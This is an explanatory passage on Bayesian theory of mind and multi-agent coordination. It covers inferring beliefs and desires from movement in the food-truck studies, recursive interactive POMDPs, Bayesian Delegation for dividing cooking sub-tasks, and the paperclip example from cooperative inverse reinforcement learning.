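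Now suppose an onlooker can't hear the growls. If he sees the player listen twice and then open the right door, he can work out roughly what she must have heard and what she came to believe. Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) makes the same kind of inference about people from how they walk around.

### The posterior, factor by factor

In the main example that Baker and colleagues used in 2017, a student leaves his office to look for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot. A building hides the far spot, which could hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

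For a single action A, the posterior is:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

S is the situation, P is what the student sees (his percept), D is his desire, and B stands for both his initial belief B₀ and his later belief B₁. The factors are easiest to read from right to left, the order in which things happen to the student.

P(B₀, D, S) is the prior. A belief divides the probability among the three possibilities for the far spot. A desire gives each truck a utility, which the student weighs against a small penalty for every step. In the 2011 version, the penalty was 1 per step and each truck's utility ranged from −20 to 100 in increments of 20. The model starts with all these combinations about equally likely.

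P(P | S) describes what the student could see. The model uses his position on the map to calculate which region the walls don't hide. Everything in that region counts as seen, although the 2011 version allowed a small chance that he would fail to notice something.

P(B₁ | P, B₀) describes how what he sees changes his belief. If he sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, his probabilities for the Mexican truck and for an empty spot fall to zero. If he hasn't yet turned the corner, they don't change.

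P(A | B₁, D) is the probability that the student would act as he did, given his belief B₁ and desires D. To calculate it, the model solves the POMDP for each combination of belief and desire, and then uses the softmax rule to turn the resulting action values into probabilities, as it did in the maze. For a longer path, the model repeats the calculation at each step, updating the student's belief while keeping his desires fixed.

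The observer can therefore infer what the student believed by considering what he could have seen and which beliefs would explain his movements.

### Why the student wanted a truck that was not there

The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building until he can see the far spot. The Lebanese truck is there. He turns round and goes back to the Korean truck.

Suppose that the Korean truck is 2 steps from his office, the corner is 4 steps beyond it, and the far spot is another 2 steps on. If he looks round the corner and finds nothing he wants, he has wasted 8 steps. Let *q* be the probability he gives to finding his favourite truck there, and let *d* be how much more he likes it than the Korean truck, measured in steps. Looking is worth the walk if:

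q × (d + 2) > 8

The 2 is the number of steps a student saves by finding his favourite truck, because he walks 2 more steps instead of 4 back. If *d* is 14, he must think the truck is more likely than not to be there. If *d* is 38, a chance of one in five is enough. Walking past the Korean truck is therefore evidence about his belief and desire together, but it doesn't establish either one.

If he now turns back to the Korean truck, which is 4 steps away, instead of going to the Lebanese truck, which is 2 steps away, he must clearly prefer Korean food to Lebanese. He had left the Korean truck in the hope of finding something better, so he must have been hoping for the Mexican truck.

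To put numbers on this, suppose that his favourite is worth 18 more than the Korean truck and any other truck is worth 10 less. (If the Korean truck is his favourite, both of the others are worth 10 less.) He gives a probability of 0.8 to the truck he expects in the far spot and 0.1 to each alternative. With β = 0.5 and equal priors for the six combinations, the posteriors are:

| Favourite truck | Truck he expects in the far spot | After he walks past the Korean truck | After he turns back |
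|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.47 | under 0.01 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Korean | either | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Baker and colleagues' participants also judged that the student liked Mexican food most, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. A model that assumes he had only true beliefs can't reach this conclusion. If he had known that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, no set of preferences would have sent him past the Korean truck and back again.

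If the far spot had been empty, the observer would have learned less from the same walk. The student could have been hoping for either of the missing trucks, and participants gave the two almost the same ratings in that case.

The model doesn't represent curiosity. In the model, the student goes to look because looking may lead to a better lunch. If the building had a window closer to his office, the model would predict in some layouts that he'd look through it first. Baker and colleagues concede that people would also describe the walk as having a goal of its own, "to see which truck is there", and that the model can't represent such goals.

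### Testing beliefs and desires together

In the first experiment in the 2017 paper, 16 people from MIT watched short animations of this kind. The layout of the buildings, the starting point, the path and the number of trucks varied, and shading marked the area the student couldn't see. After each animation, participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot before he set off. In the second experiment, described below, participants made judgments about the world instead. The table gives the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings.

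| | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost for walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The version without false beliefs treats the student as if he knew where every truck was. It still infers desires fairly well, because people usually walk towards what they want, but it is useless for inferring beliefs. The version without costs also fails on beliefs. If walking takes no effort, a student will go and look however unlikely he thinks it is that his favourite truck is there, so the model can't use a long detour to infer what he expected. In the 2011 analysis, Baker and his colleagues also tested a version in which the student had beliefs but never updated them. It scored 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

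The motion heuristic does not model planning or mental states. It adds up simple cues, such as whether the student moved towards a truck or away from it, using ten weights fitted to people's ratings. It predicted people's belief ratings as well as BToM did. Baker and colleagues point out that its predictions mostly fall into two clusters, so it does little more than separate high ratings from low ones. This criticism is fair, but the belief ratings in this experiment still give no strong reason to prefer a model of minds to a list of cues. The case for BToM rests on the same model doing well on both beliefs and desires.

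The 73 scenarios also fall into only seven types, such as "checks the far spot, then returns". People's ratings of desire hardly changed within a type, and BToM's predictions for individual scenarios did not help explain the small differences. For desires, the experiment is therefore closer to seven cases than to 73. Ratings of belief did vary within types, and the model captured a small part of that variation.

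Baker and colleagues made 78 scenarios but left out five, in which the student took a longer route than necessary whatever he believed or wanted. These had produced most of the largest errors in the 2011 analysis, so the published figures measure how well the model fits behaviour it can explain as rational. The 2011 paper, which reports correlations of 0.90 and 0.76, shouldn't count as a separate success because it evidently describes the same experiment. It has the same number of scenarios and also reports 17 recruits (six women and eleven men), one of whom misunderstood the instructions.

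Beliefs were harder to infer than desires, both for the model and for people, whose ratings of beliefs varied more. The 2011 paper suggests that this is because actions show desires more directly than beliefs. For example, someone who wants a drink reaches straight for the glass, but no movement shows so directly what she believes is in it.

### Learning about the world from someone else's search

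In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online knew what a diner wanted but couldn't see where anything was. Three food carts stood in a building, one each in the north, west and east halls. The diner liked the Afghani cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian. The Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed, and he would keep searching until he found the best cart that was open. Participants saw only his path and rated the six possible arrangements of the carts.

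On one path the diner can see the north hall from the entrance. He goes far enough to see into the west hall, then comes back and eats in the north. He didn't stop in the north at first, so he was hoping for something better. After seeing the west hall, he gave up without checking the east, which makes sense only if the west hall held the Afghani cart and it was closed. The north must then have the Burmese cart, which leaves the Colombian cart in the east. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also BToM's inference.

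BToM's correlation with people's ratings was 0.91 across 19 paths, well above all the alternatives. The motion heuristic reached only 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights. This experiment is better evidence for the model than the first because it had eleven times as many participants, it used a question that BToM's designers hadn't built it to answer, and the cues that had worked for beliefs no longer worked.

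An artificial teammate could make the same inference. If a colleague sets off for the loading bay, looks through the door and turns back, a robot in another room can conclude that something in the bay probably isn't as she expected. It could also notice when her belief was out of date and tell her, though spotting false beliefs in real human teams is harder.

### What is computed, and how

Baker and colleagues say that people infer beliefs and desires jointly, meaning that what people conclude about one depends on what they conclude about the other. They aren't claiming that people go through every combination in their heads, because BToM describes the problem that a mind solves, not the procedure it uses to solve it. This distinction comes from David Marr's work on vision.

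Their program considers every combination of belief and desire, but people may use a shortcut. An observer could first assume that the student had no particular expectation, infer what he wanted from his whole path, and then use that to infer what he expected. Solving POMDPs exactly is impractical for most sizable problems, and the program used approximations even for these small ones. An engineer can use any procedure that keeps the inferences about belief and desire linked, including a fast approximate one.

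### Beliefs put into words

People describe beliefs that are richer than a probability for each parking spot, as when they say that somebody "thinks the key might be in box 3" or "didn't know the shop was shut". *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) connects BToM to sentences like these. A language model translates each sentence into a logical formula that sets a condition on the person's probabilities. "Believes" requires a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.20 and "must" at least 0.95. Ying and colleagues chose these thresholds to fit people's ratings. A person knows something if they believe it and it is true.

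Nearly 200 people watched a player search boxes for keys that would open the way to one of four gems, and rated sentences about what the player believed. The full model's correlation with their ratings was 0.76. For a version of the model in which the player already knew where the keys were, the correlation was only 0.10. This low correlation repeats the main result of the food-truck study with new people and a new task. GPT-4o, the better of two language models from 2024, reached 0.52 when it received a detailed description and examples of human ratings, but both language models are now long out of date.

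An assistant that reports what a colleague believes should probably pick the belief that explains what she is doing, which is often not the most probable one. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, give the example of Sally, who is emptying her fruit basket to look for her keys. She surely believes that she owns a fruit basket, but anyone asked what she is thinking would say that she believes her keys may be in it. In their experiment, 41 people ranked statements about a player's beliefs by how natural they were to say. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.36 with the probability that a statement was true, and 0.81 with a measure of whether the belief had caused the player's actions. However, the experimenters had chosen statements that were all plausible, so differences in probability could explain less of the rankings.

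Language models have also made mistakes on written versions of the food-truck problem. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, described a customer who heads for a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one. GPT-4o chose among 20 explanations, each with a starting probability of 5%. Asked directly, it gave 1.2% to the correct one, that the customer liked Japanese food best and Chinese second. When it worked through the steps of inverse planning, it gave that explanation 48.4%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may answer correctly without inverse planning.

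### I model you modelling me

The student in the food-truck study has beliefs about the trucks but none about the observer. Partners in a team care that they are being watched, and each may act on a guess about what the other will do next, so each partner's *theory of mind* has to include the other's theory of mind.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) gives a simple example in which Zoe runs into Ali in a bar, infers that he probably works nearby, and picks a bar for the next evening where she is likely to meet him again. To predict where Zoe will go, an observer has to model her inference about Ali. A single Bayesian network, the usual diagram of which variables depend on which, can't represent this, because one person's choice depends on the result of an inference about another.

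Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's answer is the interactive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP the agent is uncertain about the physical world. In an interactive one it is also uncertain about a model of the other agent, which can include that agent's preferences and beliefs. The definition builds up by levels:

- At level 0, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise.
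- At level 1, it has beliefs about the world and about level-0 agents.
- At level 2, it has beliefs about the world and about agents up to level 1, and so on.

In these terms, a BToM observer is at level 1 and the person it watches is at level 0. The observer can infer that a colleague wants the stapler, but not that she is staring at it so that somebody will pass it to her, because that would require her to have a model of the observer.

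Updating a belief takes more work at higher levels. In a two-player tiger game, the tiger may move whenever either player opens a door. A level-0 player can allow for this only by trusting old growls less. A level-1 player also listens for creaking doors and uses its model of the other player to judge whether she has opened one. It must also estimate what she has heard and how this changed her belief, because her belief determines what she'll do next.

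### Does deeper reasoning help?

Theory of mind sometimes makes coordination worse. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side. They tested the effect with pairs of agents run by the language model Llama 3.3, so the results apply to simulated partners, not people.

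In one game, each agent chose A or B for 15 rounds, and both scored 5 points whenever their choices differed. Every pair began with matching choices. A level-0 agent switches after a match. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it keeps its choice. Together, these two scored the maximum of 75. Two level-1 agents each waited for the other to switch and scored 0. A level-2 agent expects its partner to keep its choice, so it switches. It also scored 75 with a level-1 partner, but it scored 0 with a level-0 partner or another level-2 agent when each agent could see only the previous round.

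Mu and colleagues conclude that partners do best when their levels are one apart. In this game, however, levels 0 and 2 behave identically, so the result depends on exactly one partner switching. The pattern was less consistent with three options instead of two, and with more randomness in the agents' choices. A pair at levels 1 and 2 scored as little as 46.5, while pairs at levels 0 and 2 scored about 65. The general lesson is probably that an agent needs to predict its partner correctly, and that more levels don't guarantee it will.

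An agent may therefore do better if it infers its partner's level in the same way as a goal. Mu and colleagues built an agent that predicts its partner's next action at levels 0, 1 and 2 and keeps a weight for each level. In one version, every wrong prediction cuts that level's weight to 37% of its previous value, which works much like a Bayesian update. This agent scored between 70 and 73 with partners of any fixed level, and about 68 with a copy of itself. Another version, which used the level with the best record so far, did slightly better with most fixed-level partners but scored 0 with a copy of itself, because both kept adapting at the same time.

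Adding levels of nested models also takes much more computation. To predict a partner at the level below, an agent must solve that partner's planning problem, which may contain further models of other agents. If the agent considers M models at each level, it must solve roughly M^*l* POMDPs for *l* levels. With ten models, that is 10 problems for one level and 1,000 for three. Each problem is also hard by itself. Nobody knows an efficient general method for solving POMDPs with a fixed number of steps, and no algorithm can solve every POMDP with an unlimited number of steps.

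An agent's beliefs also become more complex with each level of reasoning. At level 1 it needs probabilities for what its partner believes, and at level 2 it needs probabilities for what its partner thinks the agent believes. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation by tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level, but the number of possible plans remains a problem.

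No finite number of levels is always enough, since a partner may reason one level deeper. Removing the limit doesn't help either. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that a perfect reasoner would have to model a partner who is modelling it, which leads to the same kind of self-reference that makes some questions about computer programs unanswerable.

Agents in most teams can probably stop at a low level of recursive reasoning. According to studies that Mu and colleagues cite, people typically go no further than level 2. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists three settings where higher levels are especially useful: unpredictable negotiations, negotiations with incomplete information, and games of limited bidding. Each side in these settings has some reason to be hard to predict, which colleagues sharing a kitchen or a workshop usually don't.

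## How do agents use these inferences to divide up work?

The observers in the food-truck study only had to work out what the student was doing. An agent on a team also has to choose its own job, and the right choice depends on what the others are about to do. Suppose you and a friend are making a salad. If you think she is going for the tomato, you should take the lettuce. But she may have left the tomato to you because she thinks you are going for it.

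*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian Delegation, a method that uses inverse planning to choose which job each agent does. Each agent infers which job every team member, including itself, is doing, and then does the job it inferred for itself. No agent is in charge, the agents never train together, and they can't talk to each other.

### The cooking task

Wang and her colleagues tested the method in simulated kitchens modelled on the video game *Overcooked*. Each kitchen is a grid with counters, knife stations, plates, tomatoes and lettuces. All the agents act at once, and each can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put. Two agents can't enter the same square or walk through each other. An agent carries one object at a time and can pass it on only by leaving it on a counter. The team has 100 time steps to deliver the food.

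The kitchen task is a multi-agent Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends on every agent's actions and all the agents share one reward. Every agent can see the whole kitchen but not the others' plans. The recipe is divided into sub-tasks, each of which brings two things together, such as a tomato and a knife, or a full plate and the delivery square. Some sub-tasks have to wait for others, but more than one order can work. Once the vegetables for a salad are chopped, the agents can combine them before plating, plate the tomato first, or plate the lettuce first.

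The task makes three demands on a team:

- The agents should split up when they can do two sub-tasks in parallel, for example by chopping one vegetable each.
- They should share a sub-task when that is quicker or when neither can do it alone. If only one agent can reach the tomatoes and only the other can reach the knife, chopping a tomato takes both of them.
- They should stay out of each other's way.

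The three kitchens differ only in where the counters stand. In one, the agents can walk freely between the two halves. In another, they have to pass through a narrow gap, and in the last, a barrier keeps each agent in its own half. Pairing each kitchen with each of three recipes gives nine combinations.

### Inferring who is doing what

In the maze, each hypothesis was one person's goal. In Bayesian Delegation, each hypothesis is an allocation, a complete list of who is doing what. Two agents with two sub-tasks have four possible allocations: they can split the sub-tasks in two ways, or both work on one or the other. After observing a history of states and actions, the agent calculates:

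P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Π P(actions at time t | state at time t, allocation)

The symbol Π means that the agent multiplies the likelihoods of all the time steps. To get each likelihood, it compares every team member's action with the sub-task that the allocation gives that member:

P(actions | state, allocation) ∝ Π exp(β Qᵢ(s, aᵢ))

This is the softmax rule again, with one factor for each team member *i*. Qᵢ is the value of the member's action for its assigned sub-task. A member's step towards the tomatoes therefore supports every allocation that assigns the tomato sub-task to that member.

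The prior gives zero probability to any allocation with a sub-task that can't start yet, such as plating a chopped tomato when nobody has chopped one. It weights the remaining allocations by how quickly the agents could finish:

P(allocation) ∝ Σ 1/V

V is roughly the estimated number of steps needed to complete a sub-task, and the sum adds up 1/V for every sub-task in the allocation. Suppose each of two agents could finish the sub-task nearest to it in 5 steps and the other in 20. Giving each agent its nearest sub-task scores 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4, while swapping them scores 1/20 + 1/20 = 0.1. The first split is therefore four times as probable before either agent moves.

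The rule favours quick sub-tasks, even when this can delay the overall finish. A pair of jobs taking 2 and 40 steps scores 0.525, higher than a pair taking 5 steps each, although the team would finish the second pair much sooner.

An agent also infers its own job from the shared history, as an onlooker would, and ignores what it privately knows about its own intention. Because all the agents reason from the same evidence, they tend to reach the same allocation. If each started from its own plan, two agents that both meant to take the tomato could each go on expecting the other to give way. The agents' beliefs still differ slightly, because each agent plans separately and the planning is partly random.

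### A worked update

Suppose a red agent and a blue agent can each chop the tomato or the lettuce, and all four allocations start with a probability of 0.25. The red agent takes a step that it would take with probability 0.8 if it were going for the tomato and 0.2 if it were going for the lettuce. The blue agent takes a step that it would take with probability 0.2 if it were going for the tomato and 0.8 if it were going for the lettuce.

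If red has the tomato and blue has the lettuce, the likelihood of the two steps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For the reverse split, it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both have the same vegetable, only one step fits, so the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for either vegetable. The priors are equal and the four likelihoods add up to 1, so the likelihoods are also the posteriors. The last column of the table shows the posteriors if both agents take another step of the same kind.

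| Allocation | Before | After one step each | After two steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red tomato, blue lettuce | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Both tomato | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Both lettuce | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Red lettuce, blue tomato | 0.25 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |

At each time step, the agents act on the most probable allocation. After the first step, they act as if that allocation were settled, although the model still gives the alternatives a probability of 0.36. This does little harm when a mistake wastes only a few steps, since the agents update again immediately. It is riskier when an action is hard to undo or when only one partner knows the goal.

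The agents also reset their beliefs to the prior whenever a sub-task ends or a new one becomes possible. This lets them drop an outdated allocation quickly, but they learn nothing lasting about each other. For example, if one agent has repeatedly avoided chopping, its partners still think it is as likely as any other agent to chop the next tomato.

### Planning for separate and shared sub-tasks

When the most probable allocation gives two agents different sub-tasks, each plans a best response to the other. The red agent predicts how the blue agent would chop the lettuce if it ignored red's movements. Red then plans the quickest way to chop the tomato given those predicted movements. In interactive POMDP terms, red is a level-1 agent that models blue as level 0.

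Assuming that the other agent will go on with something else works badly when the two agents need each other. If a complete barrier separates them and the red agent can reach the tomatoes but not the knife, red has no useful plan for chopping under that assumption. When the allocation gives both agents the same sub-task, each agent imagines a single planner that controls them both. The agent finds the best joint plan, carries out its own part and expects its partner to carry out the rest. The joint plan can have one agent put a tomato on the counter and the other pick it up, even though nobody programmed the agents to hand things over. Each agent works out the joint plan for itself, so the two plans may not match exactly.

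### What the prior and the updating contribute

Wang and her colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four agents that each leave out part of it. The fixed-beliefs agent has the same prior but never updates it. The uniform-prior agent updates, but starts by treating all feasible allocations as equally likely. The divide-and-conquer agent rules out sharing a sub-task. The greedy agent takes whatever sub-task it can finish soonest and ignores what the others are doing.

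The table gives the average number of time steps across the nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with 20 runs of each. In the first two columns, all agents in a team are the same type. The last column averages each agent's results with the four other types.

| | Two agents | Three agents | Paired with other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
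| Uniform prior | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

These scores date from 2020 and don't measure what current AI can do, but they are still useful for separating the effects of the method's parts.

For two agents of the same type, most of the benefit comes from the prior. Removing the prior adds 15 steps, while removing the updating adds only 2.3. The second difference is barely larger than its standard error of about 2.1, which combines the standard errors of the two averages (1.4 and 1.6). Two agents that calculate the same prior from the same kitchen will often choose the same allocation before either has moved, so they have little left to infer.

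Updating matters more in a team of three, where removing it adds nearly seven steps. It also matters when the prior can't determine what each agent should do. With a complete barrier, neither agent can make the salad alone, so they have to agree on one of the three orders. Agents that don't update agree only by luck. They also get stuck when one is holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put its object down. An agent that updates can see that its partner isn't doing so and put its own object down.

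The divide-and-conquer and greedy agents failed when the barrier was complete because they can't represent two agents sharing a sub-task. Runs stopped after 100 steps, so their averages of about 71 steps include runs that never finished. They were also slow elsewhere, partly because more of their moves undid the previous one. Pairs using Bayesian Delegation made about one such move per run, compared with 17 for the greedy pairs.

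Adding a third agent barely helped even the Bayesian Delegation team, which finished less than one step sooner. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the study, describes the teams as working in a constrained space. Bayesian Delegation kept the extra cook from getting in the way, which most of the other methods failed to do, but it didn't give the cook much to do.

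### Working with unfamiliar partners

With partners of other types, Bayesian Delegation was on average only 0.6 of a step faster than the uniform-prior agent, less than the standard error of either average. The comparison slightly favors the uniform-prior agent because each agent's average excludes partners of its own type, so only the uniform-prior agent's average includes Bayesian Delegation, the best partner available. Across the three partners they had in common, Bayesian Delegation's lead was still slight. It was faster with the divide-and-conquer agent (59.1 steps against 59.9) and the greedy agent (58.9 against 60.7), and a little slower with the fixed-beliefs agent (38.3 against 38.0).

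Replacing one member of a weak team had a much larger effect. Two greedy agents needed 71.1 steps, but a greedy agent with a Bayesian Delegation partner needed 58.9. Two uniform-prior agents needed about 50 steps, but replacing one with a Bayesian Delegation agent reduced that to 36.6. A fixed-beliefs partner helped the uniform-prior agent almost as much, so the gain seems to come from having one partner with a sensible prior.

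None of these agents had worked together before, but they all had the same planner, the same list of sub-tasks and the same goal of finishing the recipe. A human partner might instead wash the knife first, or wait to see what the agent does. These results are evidence only about simulated partners that differ in how they choose a sub-task, which is a small part of ad hoc teamwork.

It is also unclear whether any simple kitchen can test coordination. *Overcooked* has inspired several test environments, and *OvercookedV2* (2025) examines the most widely used one, which is different from Wang's. Networks trained there do worse with new partners mainly because they encounter situations they never saw in training. Agents that plan afresh from the current state, as Bayesian Delegation agents do, should have less trouble with this. But they may score well in such a kitchen more because they can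 handle unfamiliar situations than because they understand their partners.

### Comparing the inferences with people's

Wang and colleagues also recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 45 who had understood the practice questions. These participants watched six scenes of two agents cooking, without playing themselves, and each made 51 judgements about which sub-tasks the agents were doing, separately or together.

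In one scene, an agent carries a tomato to the counter. At first, it could be trying to get the tomato onto a plate or the lettuce to the knife. A few steps later, the plate becomes the more likely explanation. Bayesian Delegation's probabilities followed people's average judgements more closely than those of any of the four simpler agents, and it usually agreed with people about which allocation was most likely. In some scenes, it was much more confident than people.

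The method didn't learn from examples of people cooking, but Wu and colleagues did fit one parameter, β, to human data. They chose the value that best matched these judgements, 1.3, and also used it in the kitchen simulations. The experiment extends the earlier evidence, from mazes and food trucks, to pairs of agents, but it doesn't show how the method would perform with a human partner in the kitchen.

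### Inferring who is cooperating with whom

Bayesian Delegation assumes that all agents want the same dish. In many groups, an agent first needs to know who is on its side. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) had already used best responses and joint plans to infer this. Each hypothesis was a team structure in which all three players worked together, two cooperated while the third acted alone, or each acted alone. A structure determines who plans jointly and who only responds to others, so it predicts how every player will move.

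Shum and colleagues used a hunting game in which a hunter could catch a hare alone for 1 point, or share 20 points for a stag if at least two hunters entered its square at the same moment. They showed 37 people nine scenes with three hunters and asked at three moments which pairs were cooperating. One move was often enough for both the people and the model to infer who was cooperating. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned aside for a hare, and both the people's judgments and the model's inferences changed.

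People inferred cooperation sooner than the model did in at least one scene, and giving cooperative structures a higher prior brought the model closer to people's judgments. The same model predicted people's forecasts of the next move better than one in which hunters could respond to each other but not plan together. However, cooperating hunters in these scenes always converged on the same stag, so a much simpler rule, that people heading for the same place are a team, might also have done well. Shum and colleagues suggest that tasks with doors to hold open or paths to block would be a better test.

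An agent can also use these inferences to decide how much to help others. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that values its own payoff plus everyone else's, with each other person's payoff multiplied by the probability that this person follows the same rule. Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of its own payoff to give somebody 3. It will do so if that probability is above one third. The probability starts at 0.5, so the agent helps a stranger at first and stops if the stranger turns out to be selfish.

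A player who refuses to help an agent may be selfish, or may be cooperative but believe that the agent is selfish. The agent therefore has to estimate what the other player believes about it. In simulated evolution, where successful strategies spread through a population, agents that made this estimate outcompeted fixed rules such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. These simulations involved payments between artificial players, so they didn't test how agents divide up work.

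### Limits and later versions

Wang and colleagues describe three main limits of Bayesian Delegation. The agents can't communicate, even when a few words would settle who takes the tomato. An agent that shares a sub-task also can't detect when its own part is over. If it has to pass a lettuce and then a tomato across the barrier for its partner to chop, it should go for the tomato as soon as it has put down the lettuce, but it treats the lettuce as a joint job until the chopping is done. Finally, the method is unsuited to large groups. Two agents with two sub-tasks have four possible allocations, but six agents with five sub-tasks have 5⁶, or 15,625. Wang and colleagues expect that bigger teams will need hierarchies, norms and conventions, as human organisations do.

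The most direct successor, *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026), adds speech. Each agent can say what it thinks the two of them are doing, for instance that it is cooking the potato while its partner chops the lettuce. A language model estimates how probable that sentence would be under each allocation, and the agent multiplies this probability into the posterior along with the likelihoods of the actions. An agent speaks only when it is unsure, meaning that the entropy of its beliefs (a measure of how evenly they are spread) is at least 70% of the maximum. In the worked update above, the entropy is 72% of the maximum after one step and 32% after two, so the agents would speak after the first step but not after the second.

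Groholski and colleagues also let new orders arrive during the game and hid each agent's half of the kitchen from the other, so each agent had to infer what was on the other side. For example, if a chopped tomato appeared on the shared counter, the other side had to have a knife. When the agents could see everything, speaking made little difference, since their actions already showed what they were doing. When they couldn't, the speaking agents finished 18 steps sooner on average than the same agents did without speech. The advantage was greatest when each agent had different equipment and there were three orders to fill. The experiment used two kitchen layouts and six runs of each condition, all with simulated agents. Messages carried no penalty and always arrived, but they could only state a division of work, so the agents couldn't ask questions or negotiate.

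A partner's abilities also affect how the work is divided. A person who leaves a heavy box for the robot may prefer another job or may be unable to lift it. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) present an agent that infers what a partner can do and uses that estimate in later tasks, which Bayesian Delegation can't do. The agent samples possible sets of abilities, plans how the team would have acted with each one, and favours the sets whose plans resemble what the team did.

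This worked quickly with simulated partners. Tisnikar and colleagues also analysed 225 recordings of 15 people playing *Overcooked*, who often behaved quite differently from the single best plan. Comparing the recordings with a range of reasonable plans improved the estimates substantially. The agent wasn't adapting to these people as they played, so this analysis didn't test whether better estimates improve teamwork.

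Another reason language-model agents have trouble dividing work is that identical models reason alike, so they may all choose the same job. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this the symmetry trap and avoids it by giving each agent a public role before the task begins. The agents work out the same division from the task and take the parts that match their roles, without exchanging messages. Bayesian Delegation can face a similar problem when two agents are equally close to both vegetables. The prior then favours neither split, so the tie remains until an agent's movement breaks it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) keeps the language model and adds the inference, giving the model a running estimate of its teammate's role.

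Agents can also cooperate without explicit inference about their partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a single policy trained across a huge variety of generated kitchens. In tests with people, the policy cooperated better than agents trained with a varied population of partners. The comparison doesn't include Bayesian Delegation, but it shows that training in more environments can make an agent a better partner to people, even if it doesn't calculate a posterior over what they are doing.

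All the versions of Bayesian Delegation so far assume that the agents know what the orders are. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, adapted it for a robot that didn't know which of 30 recipes its simulated human partner had in mind. The pair took turns and couldn't share sub-tasks, which removed one of the method's main strengths. Many of the recipes began with the same steps, and the robot often committed to the wrong one. The pair took 11 more steps than necessary on recipes that needed about 19. A robot that chose generally useful actions, and let its partner make the choices that revealed the recipe, wasted less than one step.

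## How should an assistant act while it is still unsure of a person's goal?

An assistant that doesn't know what its partner wants has to consider how likely each goal is and how bad it would be to help with the wrong one. It may also be able to wait or ask.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

An assistance game is a cooperative game in which a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the usual definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, transitions that depend on both players' actions, and a set of possible goals θ. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, the person's action, the assistant's action and the goal. At the start, θ is drawn from a prior that both players know, but only the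 person sees its value. After that, each player sees the state and the other's actions.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a person's reward function from her behaviour, isn't quite enough for an assistant. A robot that watched someone every morning would learn that she wants coffee, but if it adopted her reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot gets its reward when she gets her coffee.

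The other difference is that the person can teach the robot. An earlier, 2014 model by Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model her as a player who may choose an action partly for what the robot will learn from it. In their example, a person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

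Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, the robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, so it estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

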